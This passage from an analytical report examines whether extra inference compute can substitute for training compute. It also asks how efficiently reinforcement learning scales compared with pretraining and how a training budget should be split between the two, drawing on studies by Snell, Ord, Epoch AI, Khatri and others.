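On easy questions, the small model generally outperformed the larger one even with the smallest allowance. It replaced more than one OOM of training compute while using almost no more inference compute than the larger model. On questions of medium difficulty, it did better when R was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference barely helped, and the larger model was the better choice. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one.

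The design favours inference because it gave the larger model no chance to revise its answers or search, and because it leaves out the compute used to judge each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question. Snell and colleagues used those judgements to choose a method for each difficulty level, which cut the compute needed by up to a factor of four compared with picking the best of many samples. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models and likewise found that no single method was always best.

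*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters, given a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on a set of contest problems. The best method depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. The difference in training compute wasn't necessarily 405-fold, since small models often train on far more text per parameter.

If small models gain so much from repeated attempts, developers may want to train them differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces Train-to-Test scaling laws, which set separate compute budgets for training, 6 × N × D, and inference, 2 × N × k. Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts.

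One of their two methods adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla formula to represent the loss that more attempts could remove, where G and γ are two more constants to estimate. The number of attempts k falls as model size N rises, so this term is larger for larger models and shifts the best choice towards smaller models trained on more text. Their other method predicts pass@k directly, and its best choice is even more overtrained.

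Roberts and colleagues estimated the constants from 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, 21 of which they had overtrained for the purpose. They tested them on eight tasks. Four were existing benchmarks: predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), two sets of science questions (SciQ and ARC-Easy) and OpenBookQA. The other four were synthetic tests of knowledge, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning. For the same training and inference budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best conventionally trained one on all eight:

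| Task | Overtrained model | Conventional model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37M parameters) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Arithmetic | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

In the LAMBADA result, the smaller model had the advantage because the inference budget allowed it 27 attempts and the larger model only two. Both models used the same training compute, but the smaller one was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 20.

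The advantage survived fine-tuning on the three tasks that Roberts and colleagues tried, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat. It is uncertain whether the advantage holds for frontier models. Every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and some scores were close to zero. The study also used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so a user who needs a single answer also needs a way to recognise the correct one.

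### Recent models

As part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the trade-off between training and inference compute in published results for recent models. The analysis, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, combines scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with estimates of training compute, mostly from Epoch AI. It groups models by training compute and tokens used, and averages the ten best scores in each group.

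On the science test GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens over the whole test to reach 70%. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute requires about 1.4 OOM more inference compute. However, these token counts differ by a factor of only 14.4, or 1.16 OOM.

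The figure in FLOP is lower still, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups were trained at the Chinchilla ratio, the models with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters and need only about 4.5 times the inference FLOP, or 0.66 OOM. If their active parameters differed less, the figure would be closer to 1.16 OOM.

I would not put much weight on the exact number in any case.

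Each group spans half an OOM of training compute, so two models from these groups could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. The groups also mix models with different release dates and training methods. If the smaller models that used the most tokens were mainly newer reasoning models, some of the apparent effect of inference comes from better training.

The overall shape is more convincing than the rate. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and the equal-performance curves were roughly L-shaped, so beyond some point more tokens no longer made up for less training. Scores levelled off in every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, though on most tests the budget at which scores peaked grew over time as models improved. These curves compare different models, so they don't show what would happen if one model thought for longer, and they leave out repeated sampling.

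OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, but generating a token with it takes only about 1.4 times as much, because it uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller model uses 3.6 billion.

The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each gain is estimated from two points, a low and a high reasoning setting, so the ratios between the models' gains are rough.

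Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference substitutes for training most effectively on harder tasks, where larger models gain more per token. The SciCode result suggests the opposite. If the larger model gains more from thinking longer, the gap widens when both models think longer, and the smaller one has more trouble catching up.

### Why the rate varies

Much of the variation comes from how often the weaker model succeeds. A model with a small probability p of solving a problem on each attempt needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. Suppose ten times more training compute raises the success rate on one problem from 1% to 3%. The weaker model can match this with three times as many attempts. If the same training raises the success rate on a harder problem from 0.001% to 1%, the weaker model needs 1,000 times as many, and if its success rate is zero, no number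 of attempts is enough.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Google's Gemma 2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. The Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, solved none. With equal inference FLOP, Llama 3 8B found correct answers to more mathematics problems than Llama 3 70B, but the 70B model was almost always better on the programming contests.

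These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which is a fair measure when a program can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests, 250 attempts raised one model's score from 15.9% to 56%. On mathematics problems without such a check, Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems within 100 attempts and for 98.4% within 10,000. But this hundredfold increase in compute raised the accuracy of the best method of choosing an answer only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

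With a poor judge, extra attempts can do harm, because they also produce more wrong answers that look right. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this in a simplified mathematical model, where errors keep falling with more attempts if the judge is good but start to rise after a certain number if it is bad. Experiments with small language models on school mathematics also showed an optimal number of attempts. Repeated revision can also do harm. When the model that Snell and colleagues trained kept revising without a way to select the best version, it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

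It is less clear whether training changes how much a model gains from each extra attempt. Brown and colleagues plotted problems solved against the logarithm of attempts and found that the curves for models in the same family had similar slopes and differed mainly in horizontal position. Where this holds, a weaker model needs a constant multiple of a better model's attempts to solve the same number of problems, so the exchange rate is stable.

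Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyzes a simple linear model in which the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^−b. More training raises b, up to a limit set by task difficulty. Making ten times as many attempts removes 44% of failures when b is 0.25 and 68% when b is 0.5. Levi therefore recommends training until b stops rising and only then spending compute on more attempts. If language models behave this way, a follower with an undertrained model gets less from each extra attempt than the leader does. So far the support comes from simulations and two small experiments.

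### What a follower can recover

A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods can probably match the leader's usual answers on ordinary reasoning tasks by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per task. It would then complete proportionally fewer tasks on the same chips.

The leader can also use more inference compute. If it uses ten times more and the exchange rate stays constant, the follower has to increase its own tenfold again to keep up. The follower's model is also likely to plateau at a lower score than the leader's, and getting past that score takes a better-trained model.

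Extra inference compute usually can't make up for a thousandfold deficit in training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that it can do so only where solutions are easy to check, and that this takes 100,000 to a million times more inference compute per task. A follower might use that much for a few important proofs or programs, provided that its model has some chance of finding them.

Longer thinking helps least with factual knowledge. A model can sometimes work out a missing step in a proof, but it cannot deduce an arbitrary fact that was absent from its training text. It would have to look the fact up or learn it in further training.

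## Does reinforcement learning scale less efficiently than pretraining?

RL probably scales less efficiently than pretraining, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a reasoning model about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute per task. He also estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute is equivalent to a millionfold increase in RL compute, but the evidence for this estimate is much weaker. Experiments on smaller models suggest that the return on RL compute depends on the model, the training tasks and the method, and that it can fall almost to zero late in a run.

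### Ord's estimate step by step

In OpenAI's o1 charts, using 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes from these charts that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute.

A straight line through the RL figures gives a smaller number than Ord's. At 33 points per two orders of magnitude, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times the compute. An S-shaped curve gives Ord's number. Each tenfold increase in inference compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4, while each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplied them by 2, so two tenfold increases in RL compute raise the odds as much as one in inference compute.

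OpenAI's launch video for o3 included a longer RL curve, which covered three orders of magnitude of o1's training compute and one more of o3's. Over those four orders of magnitude, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. The odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of 2.1 per tenfold increase in compute, close to the o1 figure.

Token counts provide another check on the pattern. After roughly ten times as much RL, o3 reached o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, so this result fits too. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, but OpenAI has not said how much RL compute it used to train GPT-5. Ord supposes another tenfold increase because that would fit the pattern, so this comparison can't confirm the pattern. New models also differ from their predecessors in more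 than RL. If OpenAI built o3 on a better base model, as Ho and Berg suspect, RL accounts for only part of the saving in tokens.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord draws on work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson to estimate that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. He equates each tenfold increase in inference compute with a 100-fold increase in RL compute, so the same gain would take about a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord describes this as the RL equivalent of one GPT generation, because pretraining compute grew roughly 100-fold between successive GPT models from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

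| Step | Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 times the inference compute raises accuracy from 20% to 80% | o1 chart; similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles |
| 2 | 100 times the RL compute raises accuracy from 33% to 66% | o1 and o3 charts |
| 3 | 1 OOM of inference is worth 2 OOM of RL | Steps 1 and 2; token counts of o1 and o3 |
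| 4 | 2 OOM of training are worth 3 OOM of inference | Jones; Villalobos and Atkinson |
| 5 | 2 OOM of pretraining are worth 6 OOM of RL | Steps 3 and 4 combined |

Step 4 is the weakest. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, 10 times the training compute had the same effect as 15 times the search, so 100 times the training compute was equivalent to about 225 times the search. Combined with step 3, that gives about 50,000 times the RL compute instead of a million times. Villalobos and Atkinson's range for reasoning tasks, 100 to 1,000 times the inference compute, gives 10,000 to a million times the RL compute.

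Jones's programs also learned entirely through self-play, a form of RL, with no pretraining, so his result is not direct evidence about next-token prediction. It does show that RL can scale well in some settings. A tenfold increase in RL compute was worth a 15-fold increase in inference compute in Hex, but only about a threefold increase in o1.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

RL was nonetheless a bargain for the first reasoning models, because developers started from so little of it. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r):

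| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. The developer spends about 9% more on training once and gets an improvement that would otherwise require three times as many tokens in every answer. This is an excellent trade for a company with many users, even if RL has a low log slope.

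Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, increasing either one tenfold takes the same amount of additional compute. A developer that has used one unit on each would need nine more, which would raise total training compute by a factor of 5.5. At Ord's exchange rates, the extra RL is worth about as much as a 3-fold increase in inference compute, and the extra pretraining about as much as a 30-fold increase.

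In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Another millionfold increase in RL from there would multiply the total cost of training by roughly half a million. Ord expected that developers could scale RL by a further 10 or 100 times, but that cheap gains would then end.

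The factor of 5.5 is simple accounting and holds whatever the slope of RL scaling, but the claim that RL can't deliver another improvement as large as a GPT generation depends on the millionfold estimate.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

One possible reason for low returns is that RL gives a model very little information to learn from. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information pretraining and RL provide, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

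In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A well-trained model can predict much of the text, so each token provides only about 3 bits of new information.

In RL on tasks graded pass or fail, the model writes a whole attempt and receives one verdict, which carries at most 1 bit of information. It carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the verdict carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08.

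DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. The essay's guess for long software tasks is a million output tokens per attempt, which would make the difference a factor of about three million.

These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and it may learn less. A developer can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. The bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a comment on a web page.

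A constant difference in information per FLOP doesn't explain a lower slope, even if the difference is very large. Suppose pretraining with compute C gives a score of a + b × log C, and RL needs k times as much compute to learn the same amount. The score under RL is then a + b × log(C/k), or a − b × log k + b × log C. The curve moves to the right, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. For the slope to be lower, RL has to become less efficient relative to pretraining as compute increases.

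This can happen when attempts get longer during training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without worked examples, went from about 500 tokens per attempt to about 9,000 during its RL run. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute gives only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if length stayed constant.

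Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted the same test scores against training steps and against GPU-hours (hours of use of one chip). The slopes per step were mostly about 1.4 times the slopes per GPU-hour, which implies that ten times as many steps took about 25 times the compute. Longer attempts therefore reduced RL's slope by a bit under a third, much less than the threefold difference that Ord estimates between pretraining and RL.

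### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies to Ord and agrees that, for tasks a model can solve with more thinking, inference often looks like the more efficient way to improve performance. The advantage may be larger than Ord's figures suggest, since he mostly considers longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as choosing the best of many samples.

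However, RL also enables models to do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, so those tasks have no exchange rate.

Epoch AI's main objection is that the evidence for the RL slope is thin. It comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and the slope may depend on details that OpenAI hasn't published. The missing numbers are a smaller problem than they seem, because a slope needs only relative compute, and Ord found a version of the o1 charts that marks relative compute and confirms the hundredfold span. We would need the absolute amounts to judge how small the base was. The small number of points and the reliance on one developer remain serious problems.

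The other objection is that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the training cost. Better algorithms and more varied tasks may have made the slope steeper. Epoch AI cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), in which the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. Epoch AI notes that these runs used much less compute than o1 and o3.

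A doubled slope would substantially change Ord's conclusion. A tenfold increase in RL compute would be worth a tenfold increase in inference compute, and a hundredfold increase in pretraining would be worth a thousandfold increase in RL instead of a millionfold one. RL would still require more compute for a developer that has already used equal amounts on both. Increasing RL a thousandfold would multiply the developer's total training compute by about 500, while increasing pretraining a hundredfold would multiply it by about 50.

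### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 more problems from the same collection and tested the model on these every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

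R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely, and the pass rate levelled off near the predicted ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual kind of curve for pretraining, did much worse. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem when fitted to the same range, and a ceiling of 74% when fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours onwards.

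The fitted curve puts the midpoint of this run at 10,909 GPU-hours and B at 1.70, so by 100,000 GPU-hours the model had made about 98% of the gain the curve allows. Another tenfold increase in compute could add almost nothing, while a tenfold increase around the midpoint produced most of the total gain. An exchange rate calculated from the steep part of such a curve would therefore be badly wrong for the flat part.

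Changes to the setup moved the ceiling and the midpoint:

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 8B run | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer attempts, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches, 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Three repeated runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points as noise. Longer attempts raised the ceiling by more than 2 points, but getting halfway to the higher ceiling took over four times as much compute. A developer that caps the length of attempts to save compute may therefore end up with a weaker model.

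Scout has 17 billion active parameters. It overtook the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

The RL method also affects scaling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling of one early version from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better in short runs ended up lower in long ones, so a developer that compares slopes at small scale can pick the wrong method for a large run. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, undoing any single choice mostly changed how fast the model improved and left the ceiling about the same.

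These curves rise over a much narrower range of compute than OpenAI's. With B at 1.70, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain with about 13 times the compute, while OpenAI's curve rose steadily over a 10,000-fold increase. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI kept raising the ceiling with new tasks, longer attempts and better base models. Its long, fairly straight line would then pass through several shorter S-curves, and the slope would reflect those improvements as well as the added compute.

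### Larger models gain more from RL

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at how the return on RL depends on model size. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model failed and found that it fell as a power of compute:

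failure rate = constant × C^(−k)

With k at 0.1, for example, ten times the compute cuts failures by 21%. With k at 0.2, it cuts them by 37%. Tan and colleagues found that k rises with the number of parameters N according to

k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

where K is the highest value that k can approach and N₀ is the model size at which it reaches half of that. In their data, k grew much more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. At low compute budgets the 32B model even beat the 72B one, because its training steps were cheaper and it could take more of them.

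A fit to the models up to 32B predicted the learning rate of the 72B model well. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the same formulas fitted closely. The Llama models did worse than Qwen models of similar size. Llama peaked at about 50% at 70B, compared with about 59% for Qwen at 72B.

The power law may not hold outside the range of the data. It has no ceiling below 100%, since it allows the failure rate to fall to zero. The power-law fit to Khatri and colleagues' long run also had no ceiling below 100%, but that run stopped improving at about 65%.

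Still, because RL efficiency depends on model size, a leader with a larger base model can start from a higher score and also gain more from the same RL compute. This advantage should be greatest over followers with small models and matter less once both models are large. It is unknown whether the advantage continues at frontier scale, because the largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters.

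Training on mathematics improved the models on other mathematics tests, from easy school problems to AIME. It brought only marginal gains in coding and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. This fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay's suggestion that the shortage of information in RL limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. If so, slopes measured on the trained skill overstate how much RL improves a model's general ability. Pretraining on varied text improves many skills at once.

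### How far the curves extrapolate

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and, in a separate run, on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the GPU-hours.

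The straight line and the S-curve were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems levelled off and followed the S-curve more closely. Predictions were accurate for mathematics and the average over all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both curves fit. In a simplified model, RL makes a language model more likely to choose reasoning strategies that work, and both curves closely approximate the resulting progress over a short range. A developer therefore can't tell from a good fit to part of a run whether the rest will flatten out.

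The fitted slopes depended on the test and the training problems. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute in the mathematics run and by about 22 points in the run that added coding problems. OpenAI's o1 chart implies a slope of about 16 points. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the two runs had slopes of about 3 and 4.5 points. These are single runs, so some of the difference may be chance, but a modest change in the training problems may alter the slope nearly as much as Epoch AI, in its reply, supposes better algorithms would.

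The fitted ceilings are less reliable than the slopes. They were about 36% and 47% on AIME 2024, yet the same base model reached 63% after Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on a larger model's solutions. The ceilings therefore reflect the RL setup rather than the model's limit. For the mathematics run evaluated on LiveCodeBench, the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, far beyond the range of the data.

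In language models, these studies tested predictions over time only slightly beyond the compute used for the fit. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs up to about twice that compute, and Khatri and colleagues up to twice with the 8B model and 2.8 times with Scout. Comparisons between developers often involve differences in compute of a factor of 10 or more.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute, but with small game-playing programs instead of language models. The Google DeepMind team trained the programs on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, without any pretraining. They rated each program with an Elo score, a measure from chess that depends on how often one player beats another. To compare two programs, they had both attempt the same game levels and counted the one with more points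 as the winner.

Elo rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax. At either rate, a program would beat one trained with a tenth of the compute about 80% of the time. Lines fitted to results up to 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted win rates to within about 6 percentage points at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but overestimated them by about 11 points at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The average game score was much harder to predict than Elo, so whether RL seems to scale smoothly depends partly on the measure.

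Gains also showed some sign of slowing. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, programs of the predicted best size gained about 210 Elo points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax. Earlier in Craftax, a smaller network had briefly overtaken a larger one as compute increased. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the programs stopped fighting enemies when they learned to enter a dungeon, so they replaced one skill with another and didn't need a larger network. The researchers doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment.

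### What an RL run is worth in attempts

Cheng and colleagues' results also allow a direct comparison between RL and repeated sampling. They gave the Qwen base model and the version trained on mathematics up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Test | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 4 attempts | After RL, 1 attempt | Base model, 1,024 attempts | After RL, 1,024 attempts |
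| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 32.3% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 22.8% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

On all four tests, one attempt after RL was about as good as four attempts by the base model. The difference in inference FLOP is probably smaller than fourfold, since attempts became longer during training. The base model's extra attempts are much less useful without a program to recognise correct answers, while the RL gain remains.

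When models were given many attempts, the benefit of RL varied from test to test. On BoxNet, the RL-trained model did as well with 64 attempts as the base model did with 1,024. On AIME 2024, the base model ended up ahead, but by only two of the 30 problems. A developer that can check answers automatically and run a thousand attempts may gain little from RL on some tasks and a lot on others.

### From small experiments to frontier models

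OpenAI's charts, which describe systems from 2024 and 2025, are still the main public evidence on frontier models. Meta has since reported that its Muse Spark model's scores rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, according to Cheng and colleagues. That result concerns scores during training, and steps aren't equivalent to compute, because each step uses more compute when attempts get longer.

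Of the controlled studies, the one by Khatri and colleagues comes closest to frontier training. Their longest run took about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for RL on R1-Zero, but on a far smaller model and with one fixed set of problems. Larger systems probably also have a ceiling for a given model and set of tasks, but the 64.5% figure does not carry over to them, because a frontier developer can add tasks and start from a stronger base model.

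The advantage from a tenfold lead in RL compute can therefore vary widely. On Ord's estimate, a follower could match it with about three times as much inference compute per task, or about ten times as much if the slope of RL's scaling curve has since doubled. If both developers train similar models on the same tasks and are already close to the performance ceiling, the lead gives almost no advantage. If the extra RL compute lets the leader's model do tasks that the follower's model never solves, more inference won't close the gap.

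## How should a fixed training budget be split between pretraining and reinforcement learning?

Pretraining should probably get most of the budget and RL a substantial minority. A simple model based on Ord's slopes gives RL a quarter, and in a study of small chess-playing models, the best share for RL was 20% to 28%. Neither figure comes from experiments on a frontier language model. A model with more pretraining also tends to improve faster during RL.

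### A rule for independent stages

Suppose that performance equals a × log P + b × log R, where P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute, and a and b are their log slopes. The developer can divide a fixed total between P and R. The best split follows in three steps:

1. One more unit of pretraining adds a/P to performance, and one more unit of RL adds b/R.
2. If one of these is larger, moving compute to that stage helps. At the best split they are equal, so P/R = a/b.
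3. Pretraining's share of the total is therefore a/(a + b), and RL's share is b/(a + b).

Ord estimates that two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute are worth six of RL compute. This implies that each order of magnitude of pretraining helps three times as much as one of RL, which gives RL a quarter of the budget. If better methods have since doubled the gain from each order of magnitude of RL, the ratio falls to 1.5 to one and RL's share rises to 40%.

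This is a model, and no experiment has confirmed it for large language models. It does show that a developer can miss the best split by a wide margin at little cost. With slopes of three to one, the developer would need this much extra total compute to make up for a poor split:

| RL share of the budget | Extra compute needed to match the best split |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 82% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | None |
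| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 73% |

The shares apply to whichever resource is limited. If the developer has a fixed number of chip-hours, RL should get a quarter of them, even though chips run more slowly in RL. At half the speed of pretraining, that quarter would supply only 14% of the total FLOP.

The rule gives the same shares for every budget, so a leader and a follower would split their compute the same way. But it assumes that RL has no ceiling and that its slope doesn't depend on the base model. Khatri and colleagues' long run contradicts the first assumption because it flattened out, and experiments with chess contradict the second.

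### Chess models from pretraining to RL

Shen, Li and colleagues varied pretraining and RL together in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. They then fine-tuned models on written-out lines of possible moves and applied RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. They ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

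Shen and colleagues summarised the results in one law:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

Here the score is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, C is RL compute, and logarithms are to base 10. The other parts are as follows:

- **f(L)** is the score after a reference amount of RL, C_ref, which they set at 10²⁰ FLOP. It depends on L, the loss at the end of pretraining. In their fit, f has a floor of about 3%, and each reduction of 0.054 in the loss doubles the part of the score above that floor.
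- **g(N, T)** is the log slope of RL. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N. Ten times as many tokens add about 1.7 percentage points to the slope.
- **log C − log C_ref** is the distance from the reference in orders of magnitude. It is negative for a run that uses less RL compute than the reference.

If f is 40% and g is 6 points, for example, the law predicts 40% with 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, 34% with 10¹⁹ and 28% with 10¹⁸.

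Under the law, more pretraining raises the score at the reference point and steepens the RL curve. The first relationship is tighter. Ranking the models by pretraining loss reproduced their ranking after RL almost exactly (a rank correlation of −0.99 at the reference point), while the slope of the RL curve had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

### The best share for the chess models

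To find the best split, Shen and colleagues combined the law with a Chinchilla-type formula for loss, refitted to chess. For each of 13 model sizes and 260 total budgets, they compared about 400 ways of dividing the compute. They counted the usual 8 × N operations per RL token for generation and training, plus 2 × N for running a reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far.

The best RL share rose with the budget, from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model did. The measured runs showed the same trend, with the best share for the 20-million-parameter model growing from 5% to 32%. On a small budget, starting RL earlier didn't make up for the weaker pretrained model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought diminishing returns and RL became the better use of compute.

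The upward trend is more reliable than the exact shares, because many splits near the best one gave almost the same score, as in the simple model. The law was also least accurate for the largest model size, where a frontier developer would most need it. When Shen and colleagues left one model size out of the fit and predicted its results, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. Their largest budget was 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

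Chess is also an unusually narrow task. A model can learn much of what the puzzles test from human games, and its developer doesn't need it to do anything else. Language models have many uses, and Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics brought little improvement in other subjects. A developer that wants broad ability therefore has reason to put more of the budget into pretraining than it would if it were optimising for a single test.

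The best split also depends on how many attempts the user can make. The shares above are for pass@1, the score with one attempt. On pass@16, the fraction of problems solved within 16 attempts, RL helped the 20-million-parameter model but barely helped the larger ones. In some runs it hurt slightly, and more pretraining often helped more. A company that answers each request once should therefore devote a larger share of its training budget to RL than a laboratory that searches for proofs with thousands of attempts and an automatic checker.

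To see whether the pattern held in language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model mostly on mathematical text. They then applied the same fine-tuning and RL to 14 versions of the model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Lower pretraining loss again went with higher scores after RL, and the RL slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. This is evidence that the stages also interact outside chess. The experiment doesn't test the 20% to 28% share, because they used only one model size and didn't work out the best split.

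### When the RL share falls again

A larger budget need not mean a larger share for RL. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied a much simpler learner whose progress they could calculate with equations. In pretraining, the learner finds the directions in its data that carry useful signal. It then learns to make a series of yes-or-no decisions, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RL.

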